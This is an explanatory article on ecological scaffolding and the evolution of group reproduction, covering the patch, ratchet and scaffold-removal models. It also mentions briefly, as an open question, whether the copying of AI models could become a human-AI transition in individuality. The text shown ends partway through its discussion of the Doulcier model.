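# Ecological scaffolding and the internalization of reproduction, in living things and in AI systems

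## The problem: how groups come to reproduce

Ecological scaffolding is a theory in evolutionary biology about how groups of living things first come to reproduce as groups. A human body is a group of cells that has offspring. A film of bacteria on a pond is also a group of cells, but ordinarily only the individual bacteria reproduce, not the film itself. According to the theory, structure in the environment can change that by keeping cells in separate batches. Some batches die out and others seed new ones, so natural selection acts on the batches as well as on the cells. If this lasts long enough, the cells may evolve ways to do what the structure did, and the group can then keep reproducing without it. Biologists and philosophers developed the idea mainly to explain the origin of multicellular life, and a few of them have since applied it to AI.

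The theory addresses evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which entities that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. For example, mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from microbes that lived and divided on their own, but they now replicate only inside cells. *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, by the philosopher Ellen Clarke (2014), cites an estimate that single-celled organisms have evolved into multicellular ones at least 25 times. Because the same reasoning should hold at every level, researchers use neutral terms: a particle is the lower-level entity, such as a cell, and a collective is the group it belongs to.

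The biologist David Queller called a transition fraternal if it unites relatives and egalitarian if it unites unrelated partners. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* gives the standard examples: multicellular bodies arose fraternally, from related cells, while the eukaryotic cell (the kind animals and plants have) arose from an egalitarian transition, when one microbe engulfed another. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) argues that the two kinds of transition pose different puzzles. When the cells are nearly identical, the hard part is explaining how the group reproduces at all; once it does, resemblance between parent and offspring groups more or less follows. Unrelated partners can already replicate separately, so the hard part is explaining heredity, meaning how they come to replicate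 together and pass on the partnership.

### What selection requires

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for a population to evolve by natural selection: its members must vary, the variation must affect their fitness (here meaning how many offspring they leave over the long run), and offspring must resemble their parents. In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) match each condition to a property the members must have. They must be discrete in order to vary, reproduce in order to differ in reproductive success, and have heredity in order for their offspring to resemble them.

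Cells meet these conditions, but a group of cells may not. Clarke defines a transition as a change from heritable differences in fitness only among the particles, such as cells, to heritable differences in fitness only among the collectives they form. Clumping together is therefore not enough for a transition. She treats both the start and the end as idealizations, since almost every real organism keeps some conflict among its parts, and she expects a long period in between when selection acts at both levels.

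### The circle

Suppose a mutation makes cells stick together after they divide. The clump grows as its cells keep dividing, but it does not reproduce, because nothing turns one clump into two that resemble it. When the clump dies, its line ends. *Ecological scaffolding*, a page from Rainey's department at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, compares such a clump to soma, the cells of a body that leave no descendants in the next generation.

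Selection among groups cannot explain how groups first came to reproduce. Biologists usually explain complicated traits by selection. Eyes, for example, improved because animals with slightly better eyes left more young. The same explanation for clump reproduction would be that clumps that were slightly better at reproducing left more clumps, but this assumes that clumps already reproduced and passed on their traits. Selection among groups may well refine group reproduction once it exists.

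Selection among cells is not an easy substitute either. Many multicellular organisms start life from a bottleneck, meaning that one or a few particles found the new collective, and many set aside a germ line, a lineage of cells that alone gives rise to offspring. Both arrangements limit competition among the cells of a body, so Clarke concludes that such competition cannot have favoured them. They look like adaptations of the whole body, but such adaptations presuppose selection among bodies, which Clarke calls a chicken-and-egg problem.

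Much of the research on transitions centers on why cheats, cells that benefit from group life without contributing to it, do not ruin the group. Clarke objects that anyone who asks this has already assumed that groups of the right kind exist and that belonging to one is advantageous. According to *Design for an Individual*, researchers need to explain how selection on the existing lower-level units changes their relations with one another, since the higher-level unit does not yet exist and so cannot have adaptations.

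### Reuse, or help from outside

Groups can come to reproduce by reusing a trait that single cells already had. Rainey notes that in snowflake yeast, a laboratory strain whose cells stay attached in branching clusters, genes that control the death of single cells also help the clusters break apart and so reproduce. He doubts that such a trait was available in every transition.

The other solution is for the environment to supply what the group lacks. Bourrat and colleagues define an ecological scaffold as a structure in the environment that lets entities at one level have discreteness, reproduction and heredity at a higher level. The word comes from developmental psychology, where a scaffold is help that lets a learner do what they otherwise couldn't. For example, a parent walks a child across the road until the child can cross alone.

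Rainey's stock example is a pond with reeds. Bacteria swim in the water and use up its oxygen until growth slows. Oxygen is plentiful at the surface, but a mat of cells is not buoyant and needs a reed to hold it there. A single cell settles on each reed, and its descendants spread into a mat around the stem. The mat gets heavier and eventually collapses, leaving the reed bare. A cell from a surviving mat then reaches the bare reed and founds a new one.

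The mats now meet all of Lewontin's conditions without relying on any ability of the cells for group life. Mats can differ from one another because the gaps between reeds stop them from growing together. They reproduce when one mat collapses and a travelling cell starts a new mat on the freed reed. Heredity comes from the bottleneck, since the whole new mat descends from a single cell of the parent mat.

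Selection then works on two timescales. Within a mat, the fastest-dividing cells become more common. Over many rounds of collapse and founding, though, cells whose mats fall early leave few successors, and slower-dividing cells may do better, perhaps because they use resources to make the glue that holds a mat up. Mathematical models of cells living on patches, which are bounded places with limited resources, predict when the slower cells prevail.

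A real pond would be messier than the example. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology concedes that the reproductive step "is not trivial". Pieces that break off a mat would probably not keep the lineage going for long. A stranger possibility is that cheats, the cells in the mat that have stopped making glue, act as the dispersing cells, rather like a germ line, provided that their descendants can turn back into glue-makers. Natural cases of scaffolding are also hard to find. Bourrat and colleagues suggest tidal pools, where the sea refills the pools and carries cells between them, and microbes that pass from host to host in very small numbers. They attribute the scarcity to scaffolds being transient. That is a fair point, but if successful scaffolds vanish, they will seldom be found in place beside the organisms they produced, so much of the support for the idea has to come from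 models and experiments.

Internalization, which the papers call endogenization, happens when a collective comes to produce for itself a property first imposed from outside, so that the property survives removal of the scaffold. An example would be cells evolving a matrix that held them together without any reed. Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, propose testing for it by letting a trait evolve under the scaffold, returning the environment to its earlier state, and seeing whether the trait stays or reverts. Neto, Meynell and Jones (2023), in *Scaffolds and Scaffolding*, reject some writers' definition of "scaffold" as too narrow for evolutionary biology because it requires internalization. They seem right to keep the two apart, since otherwise nobody could identify a scaffold until internalization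 had succeeded.

### Herds of deer

Lewontin's conditions are too easy to meet. The evolutionary biologist George Williams remarked in 1966 that a herd of fleet deer is also a fleet herd of deer. Suppose a fast deer leaves two fawns and a slow deer leaves one, whichever herd it lives in, and fawns resemble their parents in speed. In one herd 80% of the deer are fast, and in another of equal size 20% are. The herds differ in speed, the faster herd leaves more offspring (1.8 per deer against 1.2), and its offspring are faster too. The herds therefore meet all the conditions, even though belonging to a herd had no effect on how many fawns any deer left.

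The standard measure of selection at several levels runs into the same trouble. It is an equation due to George Price:

w̄ Δz̄ = E[Cov(w, z)] + Cov(W, Z) + E[w Δz]

Here z is an individual's trait (1 for a fast deer, 0 for a slow one), w is its fitness, Z and W are the averages for each herd, and a bar marks the average for the whole population. The left side is the change in the average trait over a generation, multiplied by average fitness. On the right, the first term is the covariance between speed and fitness within each herd, averaged over the herds. The second is the covariance between the herds' average speed and average fitness, and the third covers imperfect inheritance, which is zero in this case. For the two herds, the first two terms are 0.16 and 0.09, so by this equation more than a third of the selection comes from differences between herds. Philosophers call this a cross-level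 by-product. Clarke, who uses the equation, therefore adds that something in the world, not the modeller's choice of groups, must sort the particles.

In *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, the philosopher of biology Pierrick Bourrat (2022) goes further and sorts collectives by what gives them the three conditions. If collectives meet the conditions only because of how an observer draws the groups, he calls their properties pseudo-Darwinian. An example is deer that a biologist assigns to herds only on paper.

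In another version of the example, the deer live on a savanna where grass grows in scattered patches. One herd grazes each patch, and the deer live in herds only because of the food. Predators attack now and then, and faster herds leave more offspring. These herds exist whether or not anyone counts them, but they are held together by the distribution of grass, which is external to them. Bourrat calls a collective's properties Darwinian-like when they depend on an outside cause in this way. They are Darwinian in the full sense when mechanisms inside the collective produce them and give it some resilience to disturbance. A honeybee colony, whose daughter colonies descend from a single queen, is a plausible example of the full sense, but the savanna herd is not, and neither is a mat that depends on its reed. Bourrat treats individuality as a matter of degree, with a collective ranking higher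 if it can withstand a wider range of disturbances.

### Can the environment make an individual?

Bourrat and Clarke disagree about the category of the Darwinian-like. In *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, Clarke (2013) argues that an individual must have mechanisms that perform two functions. Policing mechanisms limit selection among its parts, as a bottleneck does. Demarcation mechanisms maintain or increase its capacity to undergo selection against other things of its kind, as a boundary that prevents mixing can. A human muscle cell polices its contents very well but is not an individual, because it has lost the capacity to undergo selection at its own level.

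This account identifies mechanisms by their function, much as owls and molluscs both have eyes although the structures differ. A mechanism could therefore lie outside the organism. In a footnote, Clarke stays agnostic about whether the mechanisms must be inside the individual, and suggests that external ones may suffice, especially early in a transition, "so long as they are stable enough that their effect is heritable". She has two good reasons to leave this possibility open. First, she wants a concept of the individual that biologists can use to decide which units to count when predicting evolutionary change, and mats on reeds do evolve as mats, wherever the cause lies. Second, an external mechanism breaks the chicken-and-egg problem, since it can exist before the group it helps to create.

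Bourrat agrees that outside mechanisms can start a transition but denies that they can complete one. He first argues that Clarke's account would make a herd on the savanna an individual, which he says no biologist would accept. This example does little to weaken Clarke's account. Bourrat admits in a note that his herds have no policing mechanism and so, strictly speaking, fail her test. He also grants that the objection does not apply to cells on patches, because those cells affect one another through the food they share, so the group's fate is not just a by-product of its members' separate fates.

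Bourrat's other argument is stronger. If the conditions hold only because of the surroundings, a small change in the surroundings may abolish the collective, and an individual ought to withstand at least some change. Clarke's requirement of stability partly answers this. Bourrat replies that outside structure could hardly stay stable unless the organisms had some control over it, in which case the mechanism would already be partly internal. Tides are a difficulty for that reply, since they stay regular without any help from the cells in the pools. Still, a collective that depends on tides is confined to tidal places, unlike an organism with its own means of reproduction. The disagreement is partly about how to apply the word "individual", and Bourrat describes the two accounts as broadly in agreement. But whether a collective keeps reproducing once the scaffold has gone is a question of fact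 that neither definition settles.

People now copy AI models in datacenters and onto devices. Rainey and others ask whether this copying could become internal to a partnership of humans and AI, or to the AI systems themselves. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, say it is an open empirical question whether a transition between humans and AI is already under way, and that it is not yet clear how to think about it.

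## Models in which the environment makes groups reproduce

In the pond, slower-dividing cells may do better than faster ones because their mats last longer, but the example isn't precise enough to show when this happens. *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (Black, Bourrat and Rainey, 2019) uses a mathematical model to work that out. The model replaces the reeds with patches of food, and the collapse of mats with an event, such as wind or a tide, that carries cells from one patch to another. The 2019 paper is a preprint, and some of its numbers differ from those in the 2020 journal version.

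In the model, a single cell lands on each patch, and its descendants multiply until food runs low. No new food arrives, so cells then die faster than new cells replace them. After a fixed time T, some of the surviving cells disperse to fresh patches, one cell to each, and the cycle starts again. Cells that stay behind leave no further descendants.

### What happens on a patch

Two equations describe a patch between one dispersal and the next:

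dx/dt = (βy − 1)x

dy/dt = −βxy

Here x is the number of living cells and y is the food left, both as fractions of the patch's original food supply. Each division uses one unit of food. Cells divide at the growth rate β when food is plentiful. Time is in units of a cell's average lifespan, so the death rate in the first equation is 1.

At the start y is close to 1, so the population grows exponentially at the rate β − 1. It stops growing when βy falls to 1, because births then only replace deaths. With β = 1.8, this happens while 56% of the food is left. Cells that divide faster reach a higher peak, but their numbers also start to fall sooner.

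These are also the equations of a standard model of epidemics, with infected people in place of cells and people who can still catch the disease in place of food. Black and his co-authors point out a parallel with research on virulence, where each host corresponds to a patch and each infection of a new host corresponds to a dispersal. A strain that kills its host before infecting another dies out with that host.

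To simulate dispersal, the model in effect pools the living cells from all the patches and randomly draws one for each new patch. The expected number of new patches that a patch founds is therefore proportional to the number of cells alive on it at time T, regardless of how many died earlier.

### A fast type and a slow type

A simpler example with invented numbers shows why the timing of dispersal matters. Suppose fast cells double every hour and slow cells double every two hours. A patch has food for about a thousand cells, and once the food is gone, half the cells die each hour. A fast cell alone on a patch has 1,024 descendants after ten hours, while a slow cell needs twenty hours to produce that many.

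If dispersal comes after eight hours, the fast cell's patch holds 256 cells and the slow cell's patch holds 16. If dispersal comes after sixteen hours, the fast cell's descendants have been starving for six hours and only 16 are left, while the slow cell's patch holds 256. Fast cells therefore found, on average, 16 of every 17 new patches when dispersal is early, but only one of every 17 when it is late.

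Suppose a fast cell and a slow cell land on the same patch. When the food runs out, after about ten hours, there are roughly 1,000 fast cells and 30 slow ones. Starvation kills both types at the same rate, so fast cells still far outnumber slow ones whenever dispersal comes. Slow cells can therefore spread only if they usually have patches to themselves, which is why the model lets just one cell found each patch.

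### The simulations

Black and colleagues then let growth rates evolve. In the journal version, 2% of cell divisions produce a new cell whose growth rate is 0.05 higher or lower than its parent's. The growth rate cannot rise above 2, since chemistry and physics limit how fast real cells can divide. There are 64 patches, and every cell starts with a growth rate of 1.8, which puts the peak of a patch's population at about time 16.5. Black and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times with early dispersal, at T = 10, and 50 times with late dispersal, at T = 30. Each run lasted 200 generations of patches.

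With early dispersal, the average growth rate rose to the limit of 2. With late dispersal it fell, even though faster-growing mutants kept becoming more common within each patch. Patch sizes calculated without mutation show how strong the pressure is. At time 10, a patch whose founder had a growth rate of 1.8 holds about 2,900 cells, and one whose founder had a rate of 1.4 holds about 55. At time 30, the first patch has shrunk to a few hundred cells, while the second is close to its peak of about 45,000.

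Under both regimes the number of cells on a patch at dispersal, which Black and colleagues call patch fitness, rose quickly and then levelled off. Under late dispersal it levelled off because growth had slowed enough that patches were near their peak at dispersal. This slowing took longer than the change under early dispersal, since slower-growing mutants start out rare and have to spread against competition inside the patch. The dispersal times T = 10 and T = 30 are only examples. For any starting growth rate above 1, some dispersal times favour faster growth and others slower growth. If dispersal comes exactly at the initial peak, the growth rate does not change.

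Like the mats on reeds, the patches in this model are not organisms, and Black and colleagues call their properties only Darwinian-like. A patch's success depends entirely on how fast its cells grow. The model is structured like older models of group selection, such as John Maynard Smith's haystack model of 1964, in which mice live in separate haystacks for a time and then mix. Researchers mostly used those models to explain how costly behaviour such as altruism could evolve in groups, while Black and colleagues wanted to explain how groups that reproduce arise.

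### Helper cells

To see whether a patch could evolve something more like a body, Black and colleagues added a sterile type of cell. Ordinary cells, labelled G for germ, can divide and disperse. At each division there is a probability q that the new cell is instead of type S, for soma. S cells eat but cannot divide or travel. Both q and the growth rate can mutate. On a patch with no mutants, the equations become:

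dx/dt = β(1 − q)xy − x

dz/dt = βqxy − z

dy/dt = −βxy − cyz

Now x counts only G cells, z counts S cells, and c is the rate at which S cells use up food. A patch therefore soon has about q/(1 − q) S cells for every G cell. If q is 0.08, there is one S cell for every eleven or twelve G cells.

When S cells did nothing useful, q fell to zero under both early and late dispersal. That is what one would expect, because S cells take food from cells that could found new patches. Black and colleagues then let S cells help G cells disperse, perhaps by attracting whatever carries them. In the preprint, the chance that a patch supplies a founder is proportional to

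w = (1 + 200z)x

Suppose that a patch has G cells equal to 5% of its original food supply and no S cells, so that w is 0.05. If 8% of those cells were S cells instead, x would fall to 0.046 and z would be 0.004. The factor in brackets would be 1.8, and w would rise to about 0.083. The patch would have fewer cells able to travel but would found about two-thirds more new patches.

With this help, S cells evolved under late dispersal but not under early dispersal. Under early dispersal the patch is still growing exponentially, so each lost division also prevents all the divisions that would have followed from it. With a growth rate of 2 and dispersal at time 10, setting q to 0.08 reduces the number of G cells by almost four-fifths, while the few S cells add less than a tenth to w. Under late dispersal, slower growth is an advantage anyway. In the simulations, G cells evolved a higher growth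 rate than in the model without helpers, because making S cells already slowed the increase in G cell numbers.

S cells can also evolve under early dispersal if the growth rate can rise well above 2, because the fastest cells then use up their food before time 10. Black and colleagues doubt that this matters much in nature, because real cells are probably already close to their maximum growth rate. Further increases would need rare beneficial mutations, whereas many harmful mutations slow growth.

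q levelled off at about 0.08 in the preprint and at 0.15 in the journal version. Neither value is very reliable, partly because the journal version reports that many combinations of growth rate and q give patches almost the same success. As a result, q varied widely within single runs and took up to 2,000 generations to settle. In both versions, late dispersal favours some S cells, and early dispersal, with growth capped at 2, does not.

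Black and colleagues consider this an early step towards internalization, because selection can now act on q, a simple rule for how a patch develops from its founder. They suggest that S cells might later evolve to carry food to new patches, as a seed carries food for the young plant, so that the collective no longer depends on patches of food. Nobody has shown this in the model, where dispersal still depends on an outside event. The model also assumes that S cells are useful, so the simulations show that selection can maintain helpers but not how cells would first come to help.

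Black and colleagues also describe traits like this as hard to explain from a cell's point of view, which seems too strong. One cell founds each patch, so the G cells that an S cell helps are its close relatives. Biologists explain sterile worker ants in much the same way, by their relatedness to the ants they help. Black and colleagues reply that such an explanation leaves out the ecology, because the cells on a patch are closely related only when the environment makes single cells found patches. It is fair to say that the ecology came first, but that does not make the explanation by relatedness wrong.

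### Timescales instead of levels

Black and colleagues propose asking how a second timescale arises, rather than the usual question of how selection shifts from cells to bodies. Cells divide on a short timescale and disperse on a longer one, and a cell's long-term success depends on how many living descendants it has at dispersal. In the example with fast and slow cells, slow cells spread under late dispersal because they have more living descendants after sixteen hours, even though they have fewer after eight. This explanation doesn't require selection to shift from cells to bodies.

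The proposal makes the theory easier to test because a biologist can measure how long cells take to use up their food and how often they disperse, while it is hard to say when selection starts to act on groups. But a long interval between dispersals is not enough. When fast and slow cells share every patch, the fast cells outcompete the slow ones over sixteen hours as well as over eight. Black and colleagues therefore require variation to come in discrete packages, which in the model are patches with one founder each.

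The two timescales also clarify fitness decoupling, a term from the work of the biologist Richard Michod. During a transition, a group's fitness is supposed to stop rising and falling with the fitness of its cells. The simulations with late dispersal look like an example, since patch fitness rose while the cells' growth rate fell. Black and colleagues say their model captures and explains this idea, because they measure cell fitness over the short timescale and patch fitness over the long one.

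But if that is the explanation, the two measures of fitness disagree only when one covers a shorter period than the other. In the example with dispersal after sixteen hours, a fast founder has 16 living descendants and a slow founder has 256, and their patches can expect to found new patches in the same ratio.

Bourrat, Rainey and three co-authors made this argument in general form in *eLife* in 2022. They showed that particle fitness and collective fitness must be equal when measured over the same period, provided the mix of collective sizes in the population has become stable. They recommend tracking traits instead of fitness. Early in a transition, cells often face a trade-off between traits, such as dividing quickly and keeping the group going. Later, a mutation may break the trade-off, letting cells improve at one without getting worse at the other. Bourrat and his co-authors propose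 using the breaking of such trade-offs as a marker of transitions. This looks like a better marker than a fall in cell growth, which happens in the patch model without producing any collective that could survive on its own.

### More founders and irregular dispersal

The original model assumes that one cell founds each patch, that no cells move between patches before dispersal, and that all patches disperse at the same time. In the preprint, Black and colleagues said that further work showed the results to be robust "up to a point" when they relaxed these assumptions.

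The journal version includes simulations in which the time for growth varied from patch to patch around an average of 30. Growth still evolved to become slower, but it took longer and settled at a somewhat higher rate. When growth times vary, a patch's size depends more on luck and less on its founder, so offspring patches resemble their parents less closely and selection among patches is weaker. Varying the amount of food on each patch had a similar effect.

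Larger bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Suppose slow cells are still rare and make up a tenth of the cells that travel. If one cell founds each patch, a tenth of new patches will contain only slow cells. With two founders drawn at random, only one new patch in a hundred will, and with three, only one in a thousand. Almost all slow cells will then share patches with fast cells and lose to them.

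A later version of the model, in which individual births and deaths are random, confirms that the number of founders matters. Moderately larger bottlenecks only slowed evolution down, but past a certain size, which depended on conditions within the patch, patches evolved away from the state they reach with single founders. When the number of founders varied at random, even a very small chance of a narrow bottleneck was enough to counteract this, because slow cells need a patch to themselves only often enough to build up an advantage. This result makes the theory more plausible for natural settings, where the number of cells that reach a new place surely varies.

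Doulcier and colleagues built their 2024 model mainly to study what happens when the scaffold disappears, but it also relaxes other assumptions. The patches form a network, so it matters which patches are neighbours, and old patches can exist alongside their offspring instead of all being replaced at once.

### Communities of two species

At least two cells must travel to carry a partnership of two species to a new patch, and chance then affects the mix. Suppose that a parent community contains equal numbers of two species and that each offspring community starts with four cells drawn at random from it. On average, only six out of sixteen offspring communities will start with two cells of each species, and two out of sixteen will lack one species. Rainey identifies this puzzle about heredity in egalitarian transitions.

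Black and colleagues suggested putting microbial communities into thousands of tiny droplets, letting some droplets die, and using others to seed replacements. Guilhem Doulcier, Rainey and two others modelled a procedure like this in *eLife* in 2020. In their model, each community contains two types of cell, and communities survive and reproduce according to how close their mix is to a target. The cells' growth rates and their effects on one another can mutate. Selection among communities favoured interactions that restored the right mix as each new community grew, even if it had started with the wrong one.

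The correction works because the cells' effects on one another depend on how many of each type there are. If one type starts out too common, the other gains ground during growth. Suppose, for illustration, that growth removes four-fifths of any departure from an equal mix. A community that starts with 25% of one type will end with 45%. Its offspring may also start with the wrong mix, but they inherit cells with the same interactions, so they correct it too.

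In the community model, much of the resemblance between parent and offspring comes from how the cells behave, whereas in the patch model the environment supplies heredity by limiting each patch to one founder. But the modellers still chose the target and decided which communities would die. In nature, something about the environment would have to favour the same mix for many generations.

Bourrat and colleagues suggest one natural setting where communities of several species might undergo this kind of selection. Bacteria of several species form films on the surface of the intertidal green alga *Ulva australis*, and these films resist invasion by other species. Each alga could count as a patch and each film as a very simple collective. They admit that treating such films as units of selection is contentious. Doing so would also require evidence that films on new algae descend from particular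 older films and not from whatever bacteria happen to be in the water.

### How lucky do the conditions have to be?

These models take the patches as given, and the cells do nothing to create them. The models therefore don't provide the explanation that *Design for an Individual* requires, one that starts from the lower-level units. For many generations, food must come in separate places, very few cells must found each new group, at least some of the time, and dispersal must come late enough to favour restraint. If groups can begin to reproduce only where these conditions happen to coincide, the theory seems to explain transitions by luck.

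In the preprint, Black and colleagues accepted that such conditions are "likely rare" and suggested that this might be why transitions to multicellular life are rare. The journal version omits the remark. It partly answers the objection, since an explanation of a rare event can appeal to rare conditions. But it is weak evidence for the theory, because nobody has counted how often suitable scaffolds existed, so we can't check whether the two kinds of rarity match. Transitions could also be rare because useful mutations are rare, or because most early groups died out.

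Some of the conditions may be common. Many microbes live in animals and pass to new hosts in small numbers, so they already have discrete patches and narrow bottlenecks. If these conditions were enough, we might expect far more of these microbes to have evolved into something like multicellular organisms. Perhaps most of them spread while still multiplying quickly, which would correspond to early dispersal in the model. That would fit the theory, but someone would have to measure whether they spread that early.

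Black and colleagues predict that such microbes should often have a division of labour if they pass through narrow bottlenecks. They point to *Salmonella typhimurium*, which switches at random between two types of cell. One type triggers inflammation in the gut, which helps the other type grow, but the host's immune defences kill the cells that triggered it, making them a dead end much like the S cells in the model. For HIV they cite only hints that some lineages within a patient act as a germ line. The *Salmonella* case fits the prediction well, but biologists knew of it before the model existed. A stronger test would check across many microbes whether those with narrower bottlenecks and later transmission have helpers more often.

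Cells might also create the patches themselves. Bourrat and colleagues describe a case in which cells leave waste at the edge of their food as they feed. The waste builds up until it restricts the cells' movement and divides their surroundings into patches with clear boundaries. Selection could then act on those patches as it does in the original model. This would answer much of the objection, because the scaffold would result from something that cells commonly do. Bourrat and colleagues only sketch this case and leave the formal models to future work.

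They also never claimed that scaffolding is the only way for groups to begin reproducing, so transitions that took place without suitable conditions would not refute it. The conditions also need not be widespread if collectives formed in one favourable place can survive and spread outside it.

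## Models of what happens when the outside structure is removed

In the 2020 patch model, cells evolve slow growth because they can reach new patches only through a late dispersal event. Bourrat argues that if the barriers between patches were removed, cells could move whenever they divided, so a faster-growing mutant would have more chances to reach a new patch before its old one ran out of food. Fast growers would soon take over, and they might exhaust every patch and kill the whole population. Even if some cells survived, nothing would hold them in groups, and any grouping would be the observer's choice. Bourrat and his co-authors knew this in 2020 and presented the model only as a way for a transition to start.

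Later models are used to test whether a trait that evolved under a scaffold can last without it. The models differ in what counts as removing the scaffold, and the two that include patches keep the patches throughout.

### One gene for slow growth and stickiness

Bourrat's 2022 model has 200 patches on a grid. Each cell has a gene with a value between 0 and 2 that sets its growth rate, and the same gene makes slow-growing cells sticky. For example, the cells might grow more slowly because they make a glue. Sticky cells tend to stay on their patch after dividing, and a patch full of them is hard for outside cells to invade. Each mutation changes the growth rate by only 1% of the maximum.

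A patch can support at most S cells. All the cells die if they exceed that number and exhaust the patch, or when the food perishes after 30 cell generations. Empty patches refill. Every T generations, a brief environmental change stops ordinary division and movement and lets each patch send out one propagule, a cell that may found a new collective on a neighbouring patch. Only cells with a growth rate below 0.5 can become propagules.

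Bourrat ran the model for 30,000 cell generations under three regimes, each with 72 combinations of T (from 3 to 10) and S (from 4 to 20). Without a scaffold, cells could move to neighbouring patches whenever they divided, and the average growth rate rose from 1 to nearly 2 in every combination. With a scaffold, only propagules could move, and the growth rate fell below 0.3 in most combinations. Populations died out when T was above 8 and S was below 10, because cells usually exhausted their patch before they could send out a propagule.

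In the third regime, the scaffold lasted 1,500 generations, and cells could move freely for the remaining 28,500. If T was short and S small, the growth rate stayed below 0.5 to the end of the run. If either was large enough, fast growth returned, though sometimes very slowly. With S at 12, the population returned to fast growth during the run when T was 10, but would have needed more than 30,000 generations to return fully when T was 9.

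A slow cell can reach a new patch either by leaving on its own or by staying and perhaps having a descendant that becomes a propagule. Staying works better when T is short, because chances to send out propagules come often. When S is small, faster growth is dangerous because the patch soon exceeds its limit. A mutant with a growth rate just above 0.5 can no longer become a propagule and is more likely to exhaust its patch, but it is still too slow and sticky to gain much by leaving. When T is long or S is large, these disadvantages are smaller and cells do better by leaving.

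A cell with a growth rate near 2 would easily take over a population of sticky cells. But reaching that rate from 0.5 takes at least 75 mutations in the same direction, and the early ones are harmful. Bourrat notes that a single large mutation would destroy the collectives, and a fast-growing immigrant would presumably destroy them too. He suggests that collectives could become more resilient by evolving policing mechanisms that eliminate such cells.

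Bourrat calls the analysis preliminary, and much of the result depends on his assumptions. He linked stickiness to slow growth and allowed only slow cells to become propagules, so a mutation that broke these links might also end the collectives. Removing the scaffold also only lets cells move between patches. The environment still supplies the patches and the collective reproduction event every T generations. The cells have therefore internalized one function of the scaffold, keeping them on their patch between those events.

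Bourrat argues that complete independence from the environment is too strict a test of individuality. Radiation can make human cells cancerous, and some biologists think cancer is a return to a more primitive way of life, but humans are still standard examples of individuals. The argument is reasonable, although a human body doesn't need an outside event to trigger reproduction.

### Ratchets

Cells may also stay in groups because living alone has become worse for them, though at first living alone may well be better. The green alga *Desmodesmus subspicatus* forms colonies when it detects chemicals from the water fleas that eat it, but when there are no water fleas, single cells outcompete colonies. Early multicellular organisms may also have been at risk of losing out to single cells whenever conditions changed.

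Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, modelled populations that face this threat. Cells are either group cells or single cells, and a mutation can turn one type into the other. One environment favours group cells and another favours single cells. At the start, the type that suits the environment has a fitness of 1 and the other 0.9. In each round the population grows from 100 cells to 100,000, and 100 random survivors start the next round.

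In the model, a mutation that raises the fitness of group cells by s in the environment that favours groups also raises it by s/5 in the other environment, but lowers the fitness of any single cells descended from them by s. Each such mutation therefore reduces the advantage of going back to single life by 1.2s. The average value of s is 1/35, so about three average mutations would cancel the initial advantage of 0.1. Libby and colleagues call this process ratcheting.

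In the simulations, populations that had spent longer in the environment favouring groups also took longer to revert after it changed, measured as the number of rounds until single cells made up 99% of the population. When the initial advantage of single life was 0.5 instead of 0.1, ratcheting made no visible difference. This is consistent with the number of average mutations needed to cancel such an advantage, which is about fifteen.

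Bourrat contrasts these results with his own, saying that Libby's populations always eventually go back to single cells. But Libby and colleagues also simulated a more extreme case, in which single cells can become less fit than group cells in both environments. Some of those populations still contained group cells when the simulations ended after 300 rounds. Libby and colleagues think such cases may be common, because the cells of complex organisms depend on one another and often cannot survive alone.

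Reversion can also become rarer. If group cells turn into single cells with probability p at each division, the number of group cells multiplies by 2 − p at each step in the environment that favours groups. Selection therefore favours a lower p, and in the simulations p fell from 0.1 to about 0.001.

Lower fitness for single cells and rarer reversion can reinforce each other. When the environment alternates every ten generations and favours each type equally in turn, the best p is about 0.2, since a mixed lineage always has some cells that suit the conditions. If ratcheting reduces the advantage of single cells from 0.1 to 0.07, the best p falls below one in a million. Rarer reversion then gives group cells more time to acquire ratcheting mutations. A ratchet would harm some organisms, though. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, for example, gathers into a slug when food runs out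 but must become single cells again to colonize new places.

In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (*eLife*, 2022), Bourrat and colleagues treat ratcheting as a form of trade-off breaking, which they proposed as a marker of transitions. But ratcheting doesn't explain how groups come to reproduce. Libby and colleagues assigned cells higher fitness in groups without modelling the groups themselves, so their results concern how long group life lasts once it increases cells' fitness.

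### A fixed trait follows the environment

Doulcier and colleagues looked for general conditions under which a trait outlasts its scaffold. In their model, each patch starts with R units of food. Each time a particle uses a unit, it duplicates with probability p or leaves as a propagule with probability 1 − p. When the food runs out, the remaining particles die and the patch refills. A propagule founds a new collective if it finds an empty patch and otherwise dies.

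A heritable trait θ determines p. For each value of θ, τ(θ) is the average lifetime of a collective and ρ(θ) is the average number of propagules it sends out during that lifetime. The population can persist only if ρ(θ) > 1, because collectives have to replace themselves even though some propagules die.

In the simplest version, p equals θ whatever the other particles do. If θ is 0, the founder leaves at once and ρ is 1. If θ is 1, nobody leaves and ρ is 0. Intermediate values can do better. With three units of food, working through the possible sequences of events gives

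ρ(θ) = (1 − θ)(1 + 2θ)

which peaks at 1.125 when θ is 0.25. With four units, the best θ is about 0.36. It rises with R because a founder that leaves early abandons more food.

Selection moves θ towards this best value. When the population is steady, each collective has one successful offspring on average, so a mutant spreads if its collectives send out more propagules than others do. Each R has only one best value of θ, so if patches shrink, θ evolves to suit small patches, and if they grow again, θ returns to its earlier value. A temporary scaffold therefore has no lasting effect on this trait.

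### Sensing other particles

The result changes if particles can detect whether they are alone, as bacteria can by sensing chemicals that other cells release. In the second version of the model,

p = θ for a particle alone on its patch

p = 1 − θ for a particle with company

At θ = 0.5, particles behave the same way whether they are alone or in a pair. At θ = 1, a lone particle always duplicates, and then one of the pair always leaves. At least one particle therefore stays on the patch until the food runs out, and half the food goes into making propagules. This gives ρ = R/2, the highest possible value.

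Doulcier and colleagues used patches with 100 units of food as the ordinary environment and patches with 20 units as the scaffold. In the 100-unit patches, two values of θ are stable, about 0.41 and 1, meaning that slightly different mutants cannot displace them. The values between them form a fitness valley, where fitness is lower than on either side and lowest at about 0.66.

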